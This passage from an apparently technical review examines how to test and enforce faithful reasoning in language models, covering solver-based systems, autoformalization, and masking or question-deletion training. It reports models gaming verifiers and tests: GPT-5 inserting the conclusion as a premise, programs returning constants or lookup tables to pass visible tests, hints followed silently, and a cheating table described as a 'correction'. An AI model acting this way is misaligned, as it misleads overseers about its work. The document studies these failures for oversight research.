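The tests so far each change one thing, and most leave another route to the answer open. For a system like Creswell and Shanahan's, a tester could intervene between the modules. Suppose it has correctly answered "true" to whether Erin is green, with the usual two-step proof. The table lists five changes, along with the result to expect if the system relies on what the proof says:

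| Change | Expected answer | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| After selection, change "Kind people are green" to "Kind people are not green" | False | A selector that chose the answer first |
| After the proof is finished, ask whether Erin is cold | Unknown | The original question's effect on the selector |
| Reword or reorder the selected sentences | True | A code in which facts the system derives, or in the number of steps |
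| Use an inference module from another system | True | Mistakes that both modules make |
| Ask for an answer after each of three rounds | Unknown, then True, then True | A selector or value function that steers the proof |

*Replacing a premise.* The tester should let the selector choose "4. We know that 6." and alter sentence (4) only when ordinary code fills in the text. If the system still answers "true", its answer isn't coming from what the sentence says. If the tester edits the list before the selector reads it, a selector that encodes answers can compute the new answer and encode that instead. The answer would then change as expected, and the test would miss the encoding.

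Reversing the rule is better than deleting it, because the correct answer changes from "true" to "false", so a system that returns "unknown" whenever something looks wrong would fail. Testers should also try repairing a proof that contains a mistake. Somov and colleagues found that models more often followed an edit that spoiled a correct intermediate result than one that fixed an incorrect result.

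*Interventional Grounding Audits* (Nakamura, 2026) shows why replacements need to be chosen carefully. Nakamura replaced properties in 50 logic puzzles with invented words and checked which steps of GPT-4o's reasoning changed. The main version of the test replaced a word everywhere it appeared in the premises. It detected every case where the premise supplied the property in the conclusion, but missed 33 dependencies on facts such as "Alex is a wumpus".

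The same thing would happen with "Erin is quiet". If "quiet" becomes "zorp" throughout, the premises are "Erin is zorp" and "Zorp people are kind", and it still follows that Erin is kind. Because the answer stays the same, even a perfect reasoner would appear not to need the fact about Erin. To test whether it does, the tester has to change "quiet" in sentence (1) but not in the rule.

Random variation can also look like an effect of the intervention. It accounted for 36 of the 39 false alarms in Nakamura's main analysis. Running the unchanged puzzle several times would show how often the answer changes by chance.

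One test keeps the proof but swaps the question. If the halter receives "Erin is green" and is asked whether she is cold, it should return "unknown". An answer of "true" would suggest that it returns "true" for any proof that looks finished. The new question must have a different answer that the old proof doesn't support. *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) applies a similar rule when building pairs of questions about the same evidence, and its procedure succeeded for 3,757 of 5,169 attempted items.

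A more demanding version uses an unfinished proof. The tester gives the halter "Erin is kind" and asks whether she is green, then whether she is not green. Both answers should be "unknown". If the halter outputs "true" and then "false", it is supplying the missing step itself. Giving it "Kind people are green" with the same two questions would test one of the possible explanations for the 97% result.

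*Rewording and reordering.* The inference module should reach the same conclusion from "Erin is quiet. We know that quiet people are kind" as it does from the same sentences in their original order. A different conclusion could mean that the order carries a code, or just that the module is sensitive to wording. Removing repeated steps would test for the kind of code suggested by the bald eagle proofs. Testers should also check that rewording preserves the meaning, because when Zhang and Wu had people check 50 paraphrases written by a language model, only 36 were strictly valid.

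Another test replaces the inference module with one that has never trained on this selector's choices, and so can't have learned a private code from them. EVAL-X is based on the same idea. A large drop in accuracy would suggest such a code, though unfamiliar phrasing could also cause one. If accuracy doesn't drop, both inference modules may still share a flaw, such as copying the ends of rules. Giving both of them "Kind people are green. We know that Erin is young" would reveal this flaw, because a module that copies the ends of rules would conclude that Erin is green, which doesn't follow.

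*Fixing the stopping point.* If the system stops after a fixed number of rounds, the answer for Erin should be "unknown" after one round and "true" from the second round on. Science questions are more revealing, because the closest choice may differ from round to round. Fixing the number of rounds removes any bias in when the system stops, but the value function still influences the proof. Replacing the value function's choices with random ones would show how much it contributes.

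A dominant selector can pass all five tests because it doesn't need a code. The wrong-suggestion test from Radhakrishnan and colleagues is a better way to look for a dominant selector. The tester adds "I think Erin is not green" to the selector's copy of the question and changes nothing else. The premises are the same, so the selector should still find the proof. If it stops passing on "Erin is quiet" and the system returns "unknown", the suggestion has changed the answer, even though every step in the trace may be valid.

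## Handing the last step to a program

FaiRR ends with ordinary code that looks for the statement among the system's conclusions. In a stricter design, code does all the deduction. A language model translates the problem into a program or a list of logical formulas. A solver, a fixed piece of software that receives only this translation, then computes the answer.

### The translator and the solver

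In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues (2023) split the work into two stages, Translation and Problem Solving. In one example, a parking lot has three cars and two more arrive. The language model writes three subquestions as comments: how many cars there were at first, how many arrived, and how many there are now. Each comment also lists the earlier subquestions it depends on and the words in the problem that support it. Under each comment the model writes a line of Python, and an interpreter runs the code and returns 5. Other tasks use Datalog, a language for logical rules, or software that plans a robot's actions.

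The answer is faithful to the code because running the code produces it. Lyu and colleagues claim this only for Problem Solving. They describe Translation as "still opaque", since the code doesn't show how the model came to write it.

The guarantee doesn't cover the comments either. The interpreter skips them, and in the main experiments nothing forced them to agree with the code. A comment about cars arriving could sit above a line that subtracts them, so a user who reads only the comments could be misled about how the program computed the answer. Removing the comments from the prompt's examples barely affected accuracy on school math problems (72.3% with them, 72.8% without). Accuracy on questions about family relationships fell from 58.9% to 9.3%, so the comments evidently helped the model write the code for those questions.

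*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) and *LINC* (Olausson, Gu and colleagues, 2023) apply the same idea to puzzles like Erin's. A correct translation of her puzzle looks like this:

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| (1) Erin is quiet. | `Quiet(erin)` |
| (2) Erin is young. | `Young(erin)` |
| (3) Quiet people are kind. | `∀x (Quiet(x) → Kind(x))` |
| (4) Kind people are green. | `∀x (Kind(x) → Green(x))` |
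| (5) Rough people are cold. | `∀x (Rough(x) → Cold(x))` |
| Is Erin green? | `Green(erin)` |

The symbol ∀x means "for every x". A solver can work forward from the facts:

1. `Quiet(erin)` meets the condition of (3), so the solver adds `Kind(erin)`.
2. `Kind(erin)` meets the condition of (4), so it adds `Green(erin)`.
3. No other rule applies, so it stops.
4. The question matches a formula on the list, so it returns "true".

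LINC uses a theorem prover called Prover9, which looks for a contradiction instead. It assumes that Erin is not green. Then she is not kind, by (4), and not quiet, by (3), which contradicts (1), so she must be green. If the question is whether Erin is cold, the prover can derive neither `Cold(erin)` nor its opposite, so it returns "uncertain".

### What a solver rules out

The deduction is now sound. Creswell and Shanahan's inference module applied a rule when two different animals each met half of its condition. A working solver can't do this, because the whole condition has to hold for the same animal.

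A solver also has no background knowledge to fall back on, so in Creswell and Shanahan's rules-only test it would have returned "unknown" every time, unless the filtering had missed a fact.

The program can't fill in facts that the translation leaves out. Olausson and colleagues give an example whose premises are that a person who reads a book gains knowledge and that Harry read *Walden*. The translation didn't state that Harry is a person, so Prover9 couldn't conclude that he gained knowledge. On FOLIO, a set of logic problems that experts wrote in natural English, GPT-4 with Prover9 was right 93% of the time when it answered true or false, compared with 81% for chain of thought. But it correctly answered only 60% of the problems whose answer was true or false, compared with 75% for chain of thought. Olausson and colleagues attribute this to translations that often lost information but rarely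 added false information.

Finally, the solver doesn't learn, so it can't develop a private code with the translator, as L2X's predictor did with its selector. Reordering Erin's formulas or listing one three times doesn't change the solver's answer, as long as it has enough time to finish.

The solver also improved the accuracy of earlier models. When Lyu and colleagues had a 2022 language model, instead of the solver, work out the result of the model's code, accuracy on the math problems fell from 72.3% to 21.5%. Current models need much less help with school arithmetic.

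### Writing a program for a chosen answer

The translator still sees the whole problem, and it can write whatever it likes. Suppose the question is whether Erin is cold, and the translator is biased toward "true". The correct answer is "unknown", but any of these changes makes the program return "true":

| What the translator writes | Why the result is "true" |
|---|---|
| `print("true")` and nothing else | The program just prints the chosen answer |
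| An extra fact, `Cold(erin)` | The goal is now one of the premises |
| `∀x Cold(x)` for "Rough people are cold" | The rule has lost its condition |
| Extra facts `Rough(erin)` and `¬Rough(erin)` | Anything follows from a contradiction |

The first trick needs a programming language like Python, but the others work in ordinary logic. A translator could also leave out an inconvenient rule. If it drops "Kind people are green", the solver returns "unknown" when asked whether Erin is green.

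All of these answers are causally faithful to the program. If a tester deletes the extra `Cold(erin)`, the answer changes to "unknown", as it should. The deductions are also valid, but the program doesn't represent the puzzle. A valid proof justifies the answer only if the translation is right. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) notes that a sound solver "certifies what follows from the supplied encoding", which may not match the original problem.

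A translator writes its premises freely, so it can invent them. In this respect it is worse than Creswell and Shanahan's selector, which can only pick sentences by number.

Some tasks require the translator to supply the facts as well as write the program. To answer whether a pear would sink in water, Lyu and colleagues' model states the densities of pears and water from memory and writes them as Datalog facts. The solver only compares the two numbers. When people checked the reasoning behind the model's correct answers to general-knowledge questions like this one, they judged only 66.7% of it fully correct. A false premise can easily lead to the right answer on a yes-or-no question. In one case, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning listed Afghanistan and India among the countries in Pakistan.

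### How often translations are wrong

Autoformalization is machine translation into a formal language. Much recent work on it uses Lean, a proof assistant that checks formal mathematics. Lean checks whether a statement is well formed, but not whether it is the intended one. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives the example of a model that translates "there are infinitely many odd numbers" as "there are infinitely many prime numbers". Lean accepts the result because it never receives the English.

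In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on 227 statements from university mathematics textbooks. They counted a translation as faithful if it compiled (Lean accepted its form) and two language models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each graded its meaning at least 9 out of 10. For the two newest systems, only GPT-5.2 graded the translations.

| Translator | Compiled | Accepted as faithful |
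|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-5.2 with search, drafting and compiler feedback | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% |

Three human reviewers checked every translation in the second row that compiled but failed the grading. A majority confirmed an error in 54 of the 67, which is 23.8% of all the statements. One of the disputed translations concerns a set of matrices closed under products and inverses, but it leaves out the requirement that the matrices be invertible. Lean's library defines the inverse of a noninvertible matrix as zero, so a set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition and makes the theorem false. The reviewers graded this translation 10, 5 and 2, so people can miss such errors too.

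Compiler feedback caused much of the gap. Averaged over the other tools, it added 49.3 percentage points to the share of translations that compiled, but translations that failed the grading accounted for 22.1 of those points. Lean's error messages help a model write something that compiles, but the result may no longer match the original statement.

The newest models seem to do much better than the table suggests. A follow-up review classified only 4 of their 54 rejected translations as real errors and blamed most of the others on the judge. But Claude Opus 5.5 did the first stage of that review, which included some of its own translations, and nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. The textbooks are also public, so the models may have trained on them.

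Results for other systems are worse. In *FOL-Proof* (2026), language models produced 3,000 translations of sentences into logic. Of these, 1,288 were malformed, and 692 (23.1%) were correct according to a reference. *ReForm* (2025) presents a specialized translator. People judged 86.1% of its translations correct on one set of mathematics problems and 69.4% on a harder set.

These studies show how often translators make mistakes, but a model that only has to translate a sentence has no particular answer to reach. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, tested whether models mistranslate to get a proof. They asked GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to translate 303 logic problems into Lean and solve them. In some runs, they told the model which answer to prove, or hinted that a literal translation might not be enough.

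When one model did everything in a single pass, it usually reported failure instead of forcing a proof. These runs produced 124 proofs of wrong answers, and a language-model judge rated the translation behind 95 of them faithful. A valid proof from a faithful translation should give the right answer, but some of the problems had contradictory premises or a wrong answer key, and the judge may have missed errors in others.

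The results changed when Kim and colleagues split the task into two calls. The first translated the problem. The second received the translation and the original English, with an instruction to write the proof without changing the premises. Over three runs of each problem, GPT-5 added premises in 107 cases. In 59 of the 105 cases the researchers analyzed, the added premise was the conclusion itself. This tended to happen after earlier proof attempts had failed.

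DeepSeek-R1 almost never changed the premises in the second call, but it could make the same kind of mistake in the first. One problem states that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo and asks whether it won the most at the last summer Olympics. The proof needs a rule connecting Tokyo to the last summer Olympics, which the problem doesn't state. DeepSeek-R1 instead translated the premise about Tokyo as a premise about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. It had already written in its reasoning that this reading would make the theorem trivial.

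Replacing the second call with a real solver would have prevented GPT-5 from adding premises, which solvers don't do, but the solver would still have accepted DeepSeek-R1's translation.

Training can make the problem worse. In *FormaRL* (2025), a translator rewarded only for passing the syntax check quickly learned to write the same simple statement for every problem. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), some models trained to write programs for a verifier earned full reward with a program that returned a constant, and others called a helper function that already contained the answer. The models had found inputs that the verifier's fixed rules accept. They had not developed a private code with the verifier, because it was not trained.

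### When the translation doesn't run

A solver rejects a translation that breaks the rules of its input language, and the system then needs another way to answer. Logic-LM falls back on chain of thought, so a language model that sees the whole problem answers it without the solver.

With GPT-4, 99.0% of Logic-LM's translations of ProofWriter problems ran, so it rarely needed the fallback. On FOLIO, 79.9% ran, and on analytical questions from the Law School Admission Test, only 32.6% did. The solver got 60.0% of those right, which contributes 19.6 points to Logic-LM's overall accuracy of 43.0% on the test. The other 23.5 points must have come from the fallback, chain of thought. By this calculation from Pan and colleagues' figures, Logic-LM got more than half of its right answers on the test from its fallback, even though its reasoning is meant to be faithful.

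Logic-LM can also send the solver's error messages back to the language model for another attempt. On the law school questions, this increased the share of executable translations to 39.8%, but their accuracy fell from 60.0% to 58.8%. Pan and colleagues recognize that a valid formula isn't necessarily correct.

LINC has no such fallback. It generates ten translations, discards any that Prover9 can't read, and takes a majority vote among the answers from the rest. If Prover9 can't read any of them, LINC returns an error. A system that does fall back on a language model could at least tell the user which answers came from the solver.

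A language model can also take the direct path after a successful proof. Kim and colleagues had the model write the final answer below its Lean code. In the Olympics problem, GPT-5 added the conclusion as a premise, proved it, and then answered "uncertain". That answer was more honest than reporting the proof's result, but the proof hadn't determined it.

### Checking the translation

*Advocate for Complete Benchmarks for Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a common check in which a second language model translates the formula back into English and a third compares the result with the original. For Erin's puzzle, `∀x Cold(x)` would come back as "Everyone is cold", which clearly differs from the original, "Rough people are cold".

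The evidence for this check is mixed. In *FOL-Proof*, the stricter versions rejected almost every translation, including correct ones. Two language-model judges that compared the formula with the sentence directly were too lenient. They accepted over 96% of the correct translations but rejected only 4.8% and 10.5% of the incorrect ones. Stronger judges can do better. An expert checked 70 translations that both of Zhang and colleagues' judges had accepted and found 67 faithful.

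*Comparing independent translations.* LINC's vote compares only the answers, so it helps when the ten translations contain different mistakes. If all ten leave out that Harry is a person, the vote is unanimous and wrong. A stricter check uses a prover to test whether two translations imply each other. Zhang and colleagues tried this on 183 pairs of accepted translations and could prove 113 of them equivalent. The other 70 remained undecided because the search for a proof has to be cut off at some point. Two equivalent translations can still contain the same mistake.

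Pan and colleagues' prompts put the original sentence beside each formula, and Lyu and colleagues use comments to identify the words that support each step. The model is meant to follow these formats, but neither system rejects a formula whose source doesn't support it. Lyu and colleagues also let the model cite outside knowledge, such as the number of days in a week.

A designer could turn the citations into a real check by having ordinary code require every premise to cite a numbered sentence and every sentence to have at least one formula. For Erin's puzzle, the code would flag an extra `Cold(erin)` that cites nothing, or the omission of sentence (4). It would also have caught the premises GPT-5 added, which Kim and colleagues found by having a program compare the two stages.

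But `∀x Cold(x)` could cite sentence (5) and pass, as could DeepSeek-R1's version of the Tokyo premise. Someone still has to compare the meanings, which is hard even for specialists. While evaluating its translator, *ReForm* found errors of meaning in 16.4% of the human-written formal statements for the easier set of mathematics problems and 38.5% for the harder set.

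## Training a model to answer from its reasoning text alone

Solvers only work on problems that a model can translate into a formal language. Some researchers instead keep the reasoning in English and restrict what a single language model sees at each step. The model sees the question while it writes its reasoning, then has to answer from that reasoning alone.

### Deleting the question

Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, trained Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, to do this. In a Markovian process, the next state depends only on the current one, and here the current state is the trace. The same network does two jobs:

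1. It receives the question *Q* and writes a trace *T* of at most 50 to 150 tokens (words or pieces of words), depending on the task.
2. Code deletes the question, and the network predicts the answer *A* from *T* alone.

The probability of a particular trace and answer is therefore:

P(*T*, *A* | *Q*) = P(*T* | *Q*) × P(*A* | *T*)

In ordinary chain of thought, the second factor is P(*A* | *Q*, *T*), because the question is still in the context. If the question is deleted, it can affect the answer only through the trace.

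The training reward measures how much the trace helps:

reward = ln P(correct answer | *T*) − ln P₀(correct answer | *T*₀)

P₀ is the probability assigned by a frozen copy of the original model, and *T*₀ is the trace that copy wrote for the same question. If the trained model assigns the correct answer a probability of 80% and the frozen copy assigns it 10%, the reward is ln 8, or about 2.1.

For each question, the network writes several traces, and training makes the better ones more likely. The same weights write and read the traces, so training also changes how the network reads them. Writing and reading are thus trained jointly, with a limit on length and a reward for correct answers. Under similar conditions, L2X learned to encode a digit in the position of one pixel.

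Viteri and colleagues rely on two things to prevent a code. The network already reads and writes English when training begins, and a KL penalty lowers its score when its traces become unlike those of the original model. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.)

For comparison, they trained a second model in the same way but let it keep the question while answering. The table shows the percentage of correct answers:

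| Questions | Before training | Question deleted | Question kept |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K) | 19.6% | 57.1% | 63.3% |
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | 36.1% | 79.9% | 78.6% |
| Exams in many subjects (MMLU) | 21.4% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| Short word problems (SVAMP) | 18.0% | 42.3% | 43.3% |
| Sums of 15 numbers | 1.0% | 98.0% | 97.0% |

Deleting the question lowered scores by 3.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.2 points on MMLU. Of the differences on the five sets, only the losses on MMLU and GSM8K are larger than the margins of error.

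The large gains over the untrained model partly reflect the length limit, since some of what the model learned was to finish a problem within it. In one printed example, the untrained model uses all the permitted length for general advice about adding numbers, without doing the addition.

### Damaging the trace

To test whether the answers depend on the traces, Viteri and colleagues deleted random tokens, replaced characters or digits, and cut text from the beginning or the end. They damaged between 20% and 100% of each trace and measured how much accuracy each model lost.

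The model without the question lost more than the model that kept it on four of the five sets, by between 4.4 percentage points (MMLU) and 25.0 (ARC-Challenge). On the fifth set, the sums, it lost 1.5 points less.

Much of this difference follows from the design, because deleting the entire trace leaves one model with nothing to work from while the other still has the question. The test confirms that the deletion works, but it provides little evidence about which part of the trace the model uses.

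The results for cutting text are more informative. On ARC-Challenge, cutting from the beginning lowered the score of the model without the question by 43.9 points more than the other model's, compared with 6.9 points more when cutting from the end. On GSM8K, the gap was larger for cuts from the end (10.5 points) than for cuts from the beginning (4.4). One possible explanation is that the answer comes before its justification in the science traces but after the working in the math traces. However, each figure is a difference between two models, and the paper includes no science traces that would settle this.

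### A trace that states the answer

In one trace from near the end of training, the model adds 15 numbers one at a time, ending with "683 + 78 = 761" and then "The answer is 761." Every step is correct, but the network can answer from this trace by copying the last number.

A trace that said only "The answer is 761" would earn a high reward, damaging it would change the answer, and any other language model could read it. So the tests show that the answer depends on the text, but not that it depends on the reasoning in the text.

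The restriction also comes too late to prevent this, because code deletes the question only after the model has written "761". While writing it, the model can still see the question and all the earlier steps, as in ordinary chain of thought. In Creswell and Shanahan's system, the inference module writes every conclusion without seeing the question.

Viteri and colleagues "do not claim full faithfulness", and they acknowledge that the model could work out the answer while reading the question and then write a justification for it. But they consider this unlikely in practice, because a network does only a fixed amount of computation for each token it reads. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to work through it in writing.

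This is convincing for the sums. Before training, the model would list the numbers and then give a wrong total, so it apparently couldn't add them all at once.

It is much less convincing for the science questions. When Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *CASE*, replaced all of the original Llama 3.1 8B's reasoning on ARC-Challenge with dots, only 13.6% of its answers changed. So for most of these questions, the model doesn't need written reasoning to reach its usual answer, and it could easily be choosing the answer before it writes the explanation.

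The KL penalty doesn't help with this problem either. It discourages strange text, but an ordinary explanation that ends with "The answer is..." is what the original model would write. Wang and colleagues similarly warn that forcing the trace alone to determine the answer from the start of training may produce traces that "simply reveal the answer".

A model can also get around the restriction by copying the question into its reasoning. In one GSM8K problem, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, 10 times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference between their weights. The model's trace begins by restating both facts. After code deletes the question, the model could solve the problem again from those facts and ignore the calculation that follows.

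More careful edits could distinguish these possibilities. In the trace for the sum, a tester could change only an early step, to "48 + 35 = 93". If the model still answers 761, it isn't using that step. The tester could then cut the trace off after "683 + 78 =" and change 683 to 693. A model that continues the calculation should answer 771. The published tests replace digits at random throughout the trace, including in the final answer, so they can't distinguish calculating from copying.

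### Letting other models read the trace

If a model has developed a private code, another model shouldn't be able to read it. Viteri and colleagues took the traces that Llama wrote for GSM8K problems during training and gave them to Mistral 7B, Phi-3.5 Mini and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019. They measured how much each trace raised the probability that these models gave the correct answer, compared with a trace from the original Llama.

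On average across three runs, the traces became more useful to Llama and the other three models at about the same time during training. A similar test on Wikipedia articles, with Mistral writing and Llama reading, showed the same pattern.

This is good evidence against a private code like L2X's. The other models had never trained on Llama's traces, so whatever helped them must have been fairly ordinary English. Unlike EVAL-X, they needed no special training before the test.

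But a trace could contain both plain English and a code. Even if every model's scores rise over time, Llama could still get more from its own traces than an equally capable model would. As with a borrowed inference module, though, that gap could come from unfamiliar phrasing rather than a code.

Two models trained on similar text may also share associations. If both link cheerful wording with "true", a cheerful trace could convey that answer to both without stating it.

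Viteri and colleagues find GPT-2's results especially reassuring because such a weak model couldn't decode a sophisticated code. But GPT-2 is also poor at arithmetic. If a trace raises the probability GPT-2 gives to 108 in the frog problem, that is most likely because the trace ends by saying the largest frog weighs 108 more pounds. GPT-2's success suggests that the trace states the answer openly, but it is weak evidence that the answer came from the steps. Viteri and colleagues leave direct studies with human readers for later.

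### Hiding the question inside the network

When a language model produces a token, it draws on internal states it computed for earlier tokens, a process called attention. CASE, a system by Wang and colleagues, lets the model attend to the question while it writes its reasoning. The question stays in the input during the answer, but a mask stops the answer tokens from attending to it. Unlike some methods, CASE keeps this mask in place when people use the model.

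CASE also trains the model on four kinds of example:

- ordinary questions with reasoning and a correct answer;
- the same questions with reasoning that leads to a different answer, which the model must then give;
- questions with a misleading sentence such as "An MIT professor believes the answer is...", where the answer should stay the same;
- reasoning with the question removed.

Wang and colleagues tested the training and the mask separately, so their results show how much each contributes. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B on ARC-Challenge. The last three columns give the percentage of answers that changed after each edit. A faithful model should have high values in the first two of these columns and a low value in the third.

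| Version | Correct | Reasoning replaced by dots | Reasoning for another answer | Different question, same reasoning |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 86.2% | 13.6% | 97.2% | 32.4% |
| Training only | 88.8% | 14.0% | 99.8% | 18.8% |
| Mask only | 84.4% | 56.0% | 97.8% | 2.8% |
| Both | 86.8% | 62.4% | 98.4% | 0.8% |

The original model already changed its answer 97.2% of the time when it received reasoning for a different answer, even though it rarely needed its own reasoning. A model can follow whatever conclusion the text states and still be able to answer without the text, so high scores in that column are weak evidence that a model depends on its reasoning.

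With the dots, training barely increased the share of changed answers, from 13.6% to 14.0%, while the mask alone raised it to 56.0%. Training reduced the effect of a new question, but the mask reduced it much further.

Unlike deleting the question, masking it can let information about it reach the answer without appearing in the trace's words. While writing "Erin is kind", the model can attend to a question about whether Erin is green. The internal states for those three words may then contain information about green, or even the answer, and the answer tokens can attend to these states. So the question can affect the answer only through the trace's internal states, but not necessarily through its words. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and count such information as passing through the reasoning, but someone who can only read the words couldn't see it.

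Another of their results suggests that this matters. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, they masked different shares of the question. When they masked all of it and kept the reasoning text fixed, swapping in a different question still changed 65.0% of the answers. Choosing between the two answers at random would change only half, so the new question probably affected the answers through the internal states.

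Wang and colleagues also tried deleting the question, so that the model rereads only its reasoning text and the answer options. Changing the question still changed 20.2% of the answers on ARC-Easy, against 0.2% with the mask. Because the model never receives the question in this version, the options or something else in the prompt may have changed too. Wang and colleagues prefer the mask, which was also slightly more accurate (94.4% against 93.8%), but deletion gives a stronger guarantee that the answer depends only on the written text.

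Wang and colleagues had the same difficulty with yes-or-no questions as Creswell and Shanahan did. In the main experiments, they masked only 80% of each StrategyQA question so that the model could tell which statement it was judging.

### Masks that apply only during training

Jia and colleagues use similar masks, but only while training the model. Their methods come from the three requirements for a faithful trace mentioned earlier. With *X* for the prompt, *T* for the trace and *A* for the answer, the formulas are:

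- *Sufficiency:* H(*A* | *T*), the remaining uncertainty, is low.
- *Completeness:* I(*X*; *A* | *T*), the information that the prompt adds, is close to zero.
- *Necessity:* *A* depends causally on *T*.

A trace containing only "The answer is 761" meets all three, because they concern how information reaches the answer and don't require any reasoning.

Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a language model, so Jia and colleagues approximate them. For sufficiency, they use a separate model to estimate how uncertain the answer is given only the trace. They approximate each of the other two quantities in two ways. The first is to mask the prompt or the trace and compare the model's answer probabilities with and without it. The second uses gradients, which show how strongly the answer responds to tiny changes in each token's representation. The model is probably taking the direct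 path if the answer responds mostly to the prompt, and probably using its reasoning if the answer responds mostly to the trace.

To check the measures, they gave two models difficult science questions with hints and kept the cases where a hint changed the answer. According to four language-model judges, the reasoning acknowledged the hint's influence in 89.4% of cases for Qwen3-8B and 54.3% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B. The sufficiency measure and both gradient measures also rated Qwen as more faithful. The mask-based necessity measure incorrectly rated DeepSeek as more faithful, and the mask-based completeness measure became unreliable when a model was nearly certain of its answer. Because the check involves only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have had a 50% chance of ranking them correctly.

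Jia and colleagues then used the same ideas in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several responses, a program scores them, and an update adjusts the model's weights to make good responses more likely. They tried four changes to the update:

- *Update mask.* When the program recalculates the probability of an answer, it blocks attention from the answer to the prompt.
- *Gradient mask.* The calculation runs as usual, but the part of the update that would strengthen those attention links is set to zero.
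- *CoT Gradient.* Only the positions in the reasoning text contribute directly to the changes in the weights.
- *FACT.* The program adds a small disturbance to the prompt's internal representation, chosen to do the most harm, and trains the model to do well despite it.

In all four methods, the model writes its reasoning and answer during training with the whole prompt in view, and the methods' changes apply only when the program computes the update. After training, the model can still attend to the prompt while answering, and how much it does so depends on what it learned. These methods encourage faithfulness, whereas deleting the question or keeping a mask in place builds a restriction into the system.

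This difference may matter, because Wang and colleagues' training alone barely changed the result of the test with dots. They used another kind of training, so their result may not carry over to Jia and colleagues' models. This could be tested by switching on the update mask while one of those trained models answers questions. If accuracy held up, the mask could stay on.

The first experiment used arithmetic problems that each came with a hint, such as "A Stanford professor guessed 12", and the guess was right 75% of the time. With ordinary training, a small model increasingly followed the guess, right or wrong, but seldom mentioned it. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often. CoT Gradient also made it considerably more accurate when the guess was wrong.

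Jia and colleagues then changed the guess in either the prompt or the reasoning to see which change affected the answer more. With ordinary training, the copy in the prompt had a growing effect. With CoT Gradient and the two masks, the copy in the reasoning had at least roughly as much effect as the one in the prompt, so the model was using the mentions in its reasoning to produce the answer.

In the second experiment, models had to fix faulty programs and earned a reward for passing visible tests. They soon passed nearly all of these tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. Many of their programs were lookup tables that listed the visible test inputs with the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the models almost never disclosed this in their reasoning. The gradient mask didn't help, but the other three methods made the models disclose the table much more often.

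The main measure counted a table as disclosed when its code also appeared in the reasoning. In the printed example, the model writes the table in its reasoning, calls it a corrected version of the program, and then repeats it as the answer. This is another trace that states the answer. It is very useful to someone looking for cheating, who can see the table before the program runs. But the model doesn't explain why it chose to cheat, and calling the table a correction is misleading.

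The last experiment trained a model on mathematics problems from DAPO-Math without any hints and added wrong hints only at test time. Jia and colleagues compared only CoT Gradient with ordinary training, because the two masks needed too much memory and computation at this scale. The two models were equally accurate without hints and followed wrong hints at similar rates. When the CoT Gradient model followed a hint, the hint appeared in its reasoning about 90% of the time, while hints appeared less and less often in the ordinarily trained model's reasoning as training continued.

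### Hiding parts of the reasoning

Several recent systems also limit what later steps can see, mostly to save memory and computation. They tend to hide old reasoning and keep the question, which is the opposite of what Viteri and colleagues do.

Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, train a model to reason in chunks of about 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, code keeps the question and the last part of the reasoning and deletes most of the rest. The model has to write down whatever it needs before the deletion, so its later steps rely on the text that remains, but it can start again from the question at any point. Aghajohari and colleagues report results on accuracy and computing time, and estimate that training for very long reasoning would take 7 months on one H100 chip instead of 27.

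*HybridThinker* (2026) also keeps the question visible throughout. It hides most of each reasoning step from later steps and passes on a few "memory" tokens, again for efficiency. In *Structured Thoughts For Improved Reasoning And Context Pruning* (2026), the model alternates between rough work and a short statement of the outcome, and later steps can attend only to the outcomes. According to the paper, the rough work isn't completely lost, because the internal states of each outcome were computed from it. That helps accuracy, but it leaves the same gap as in CASE, because those states can pass on information that isn't in the outcome's text.

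*Register Tokens for Bounded-State Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) comes closer to hiding the question. It describes a model that carries information from one chunk of text to the next in special tokens called registers. Early in training, the model could ignore the registers and solve the problem again from the prompt, so the training procedure hides the prompt in some examples. Viteri and colleagues deleted the question because of the same worry. However, the registers hold numbers instead of words, so people couldn't read the reasoning in them even if the model relied on them completely.

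Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) set the strictest requirement in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, a study of self-driving cars. They consider a model that describes the scene, justifies a maneuver, names it and then plots a path. They define reasoning as faithful when each stage depends only on the one before it, so the path would depend only on the named maneuver. If someone changed "keep lane" to "turn right", a faithful model would have to turn the car right, whatever the cameras showed.

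In Foutter and colleagues' model, every stage can still use the camera images. A second model, called Pinocchio, scores whether the stages agree with the scene and with each other, and training rewards agreement. Foutter and colleagues tested the trained model on edited images, for example with an obstacle added or removed, and found it 1.6 times as responsive to rare situations as a leading model. But a new image can change the explanation and the path separately, so this test doesn't show that the path depends on the explanation. They also prove that a model meeting their strict definition would always give consistent explanations, but note that a model can give perfectly consistent explanations and choose its path without using them.

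## Reasoning text with no restriction

Most language models that reason in writing work without these limits. When such a model answers, it can see the question and everything it has written so far, so its answer can depend on the question directly, on the trace, or on both. Researchers need experiments to measure how much a model uses each.

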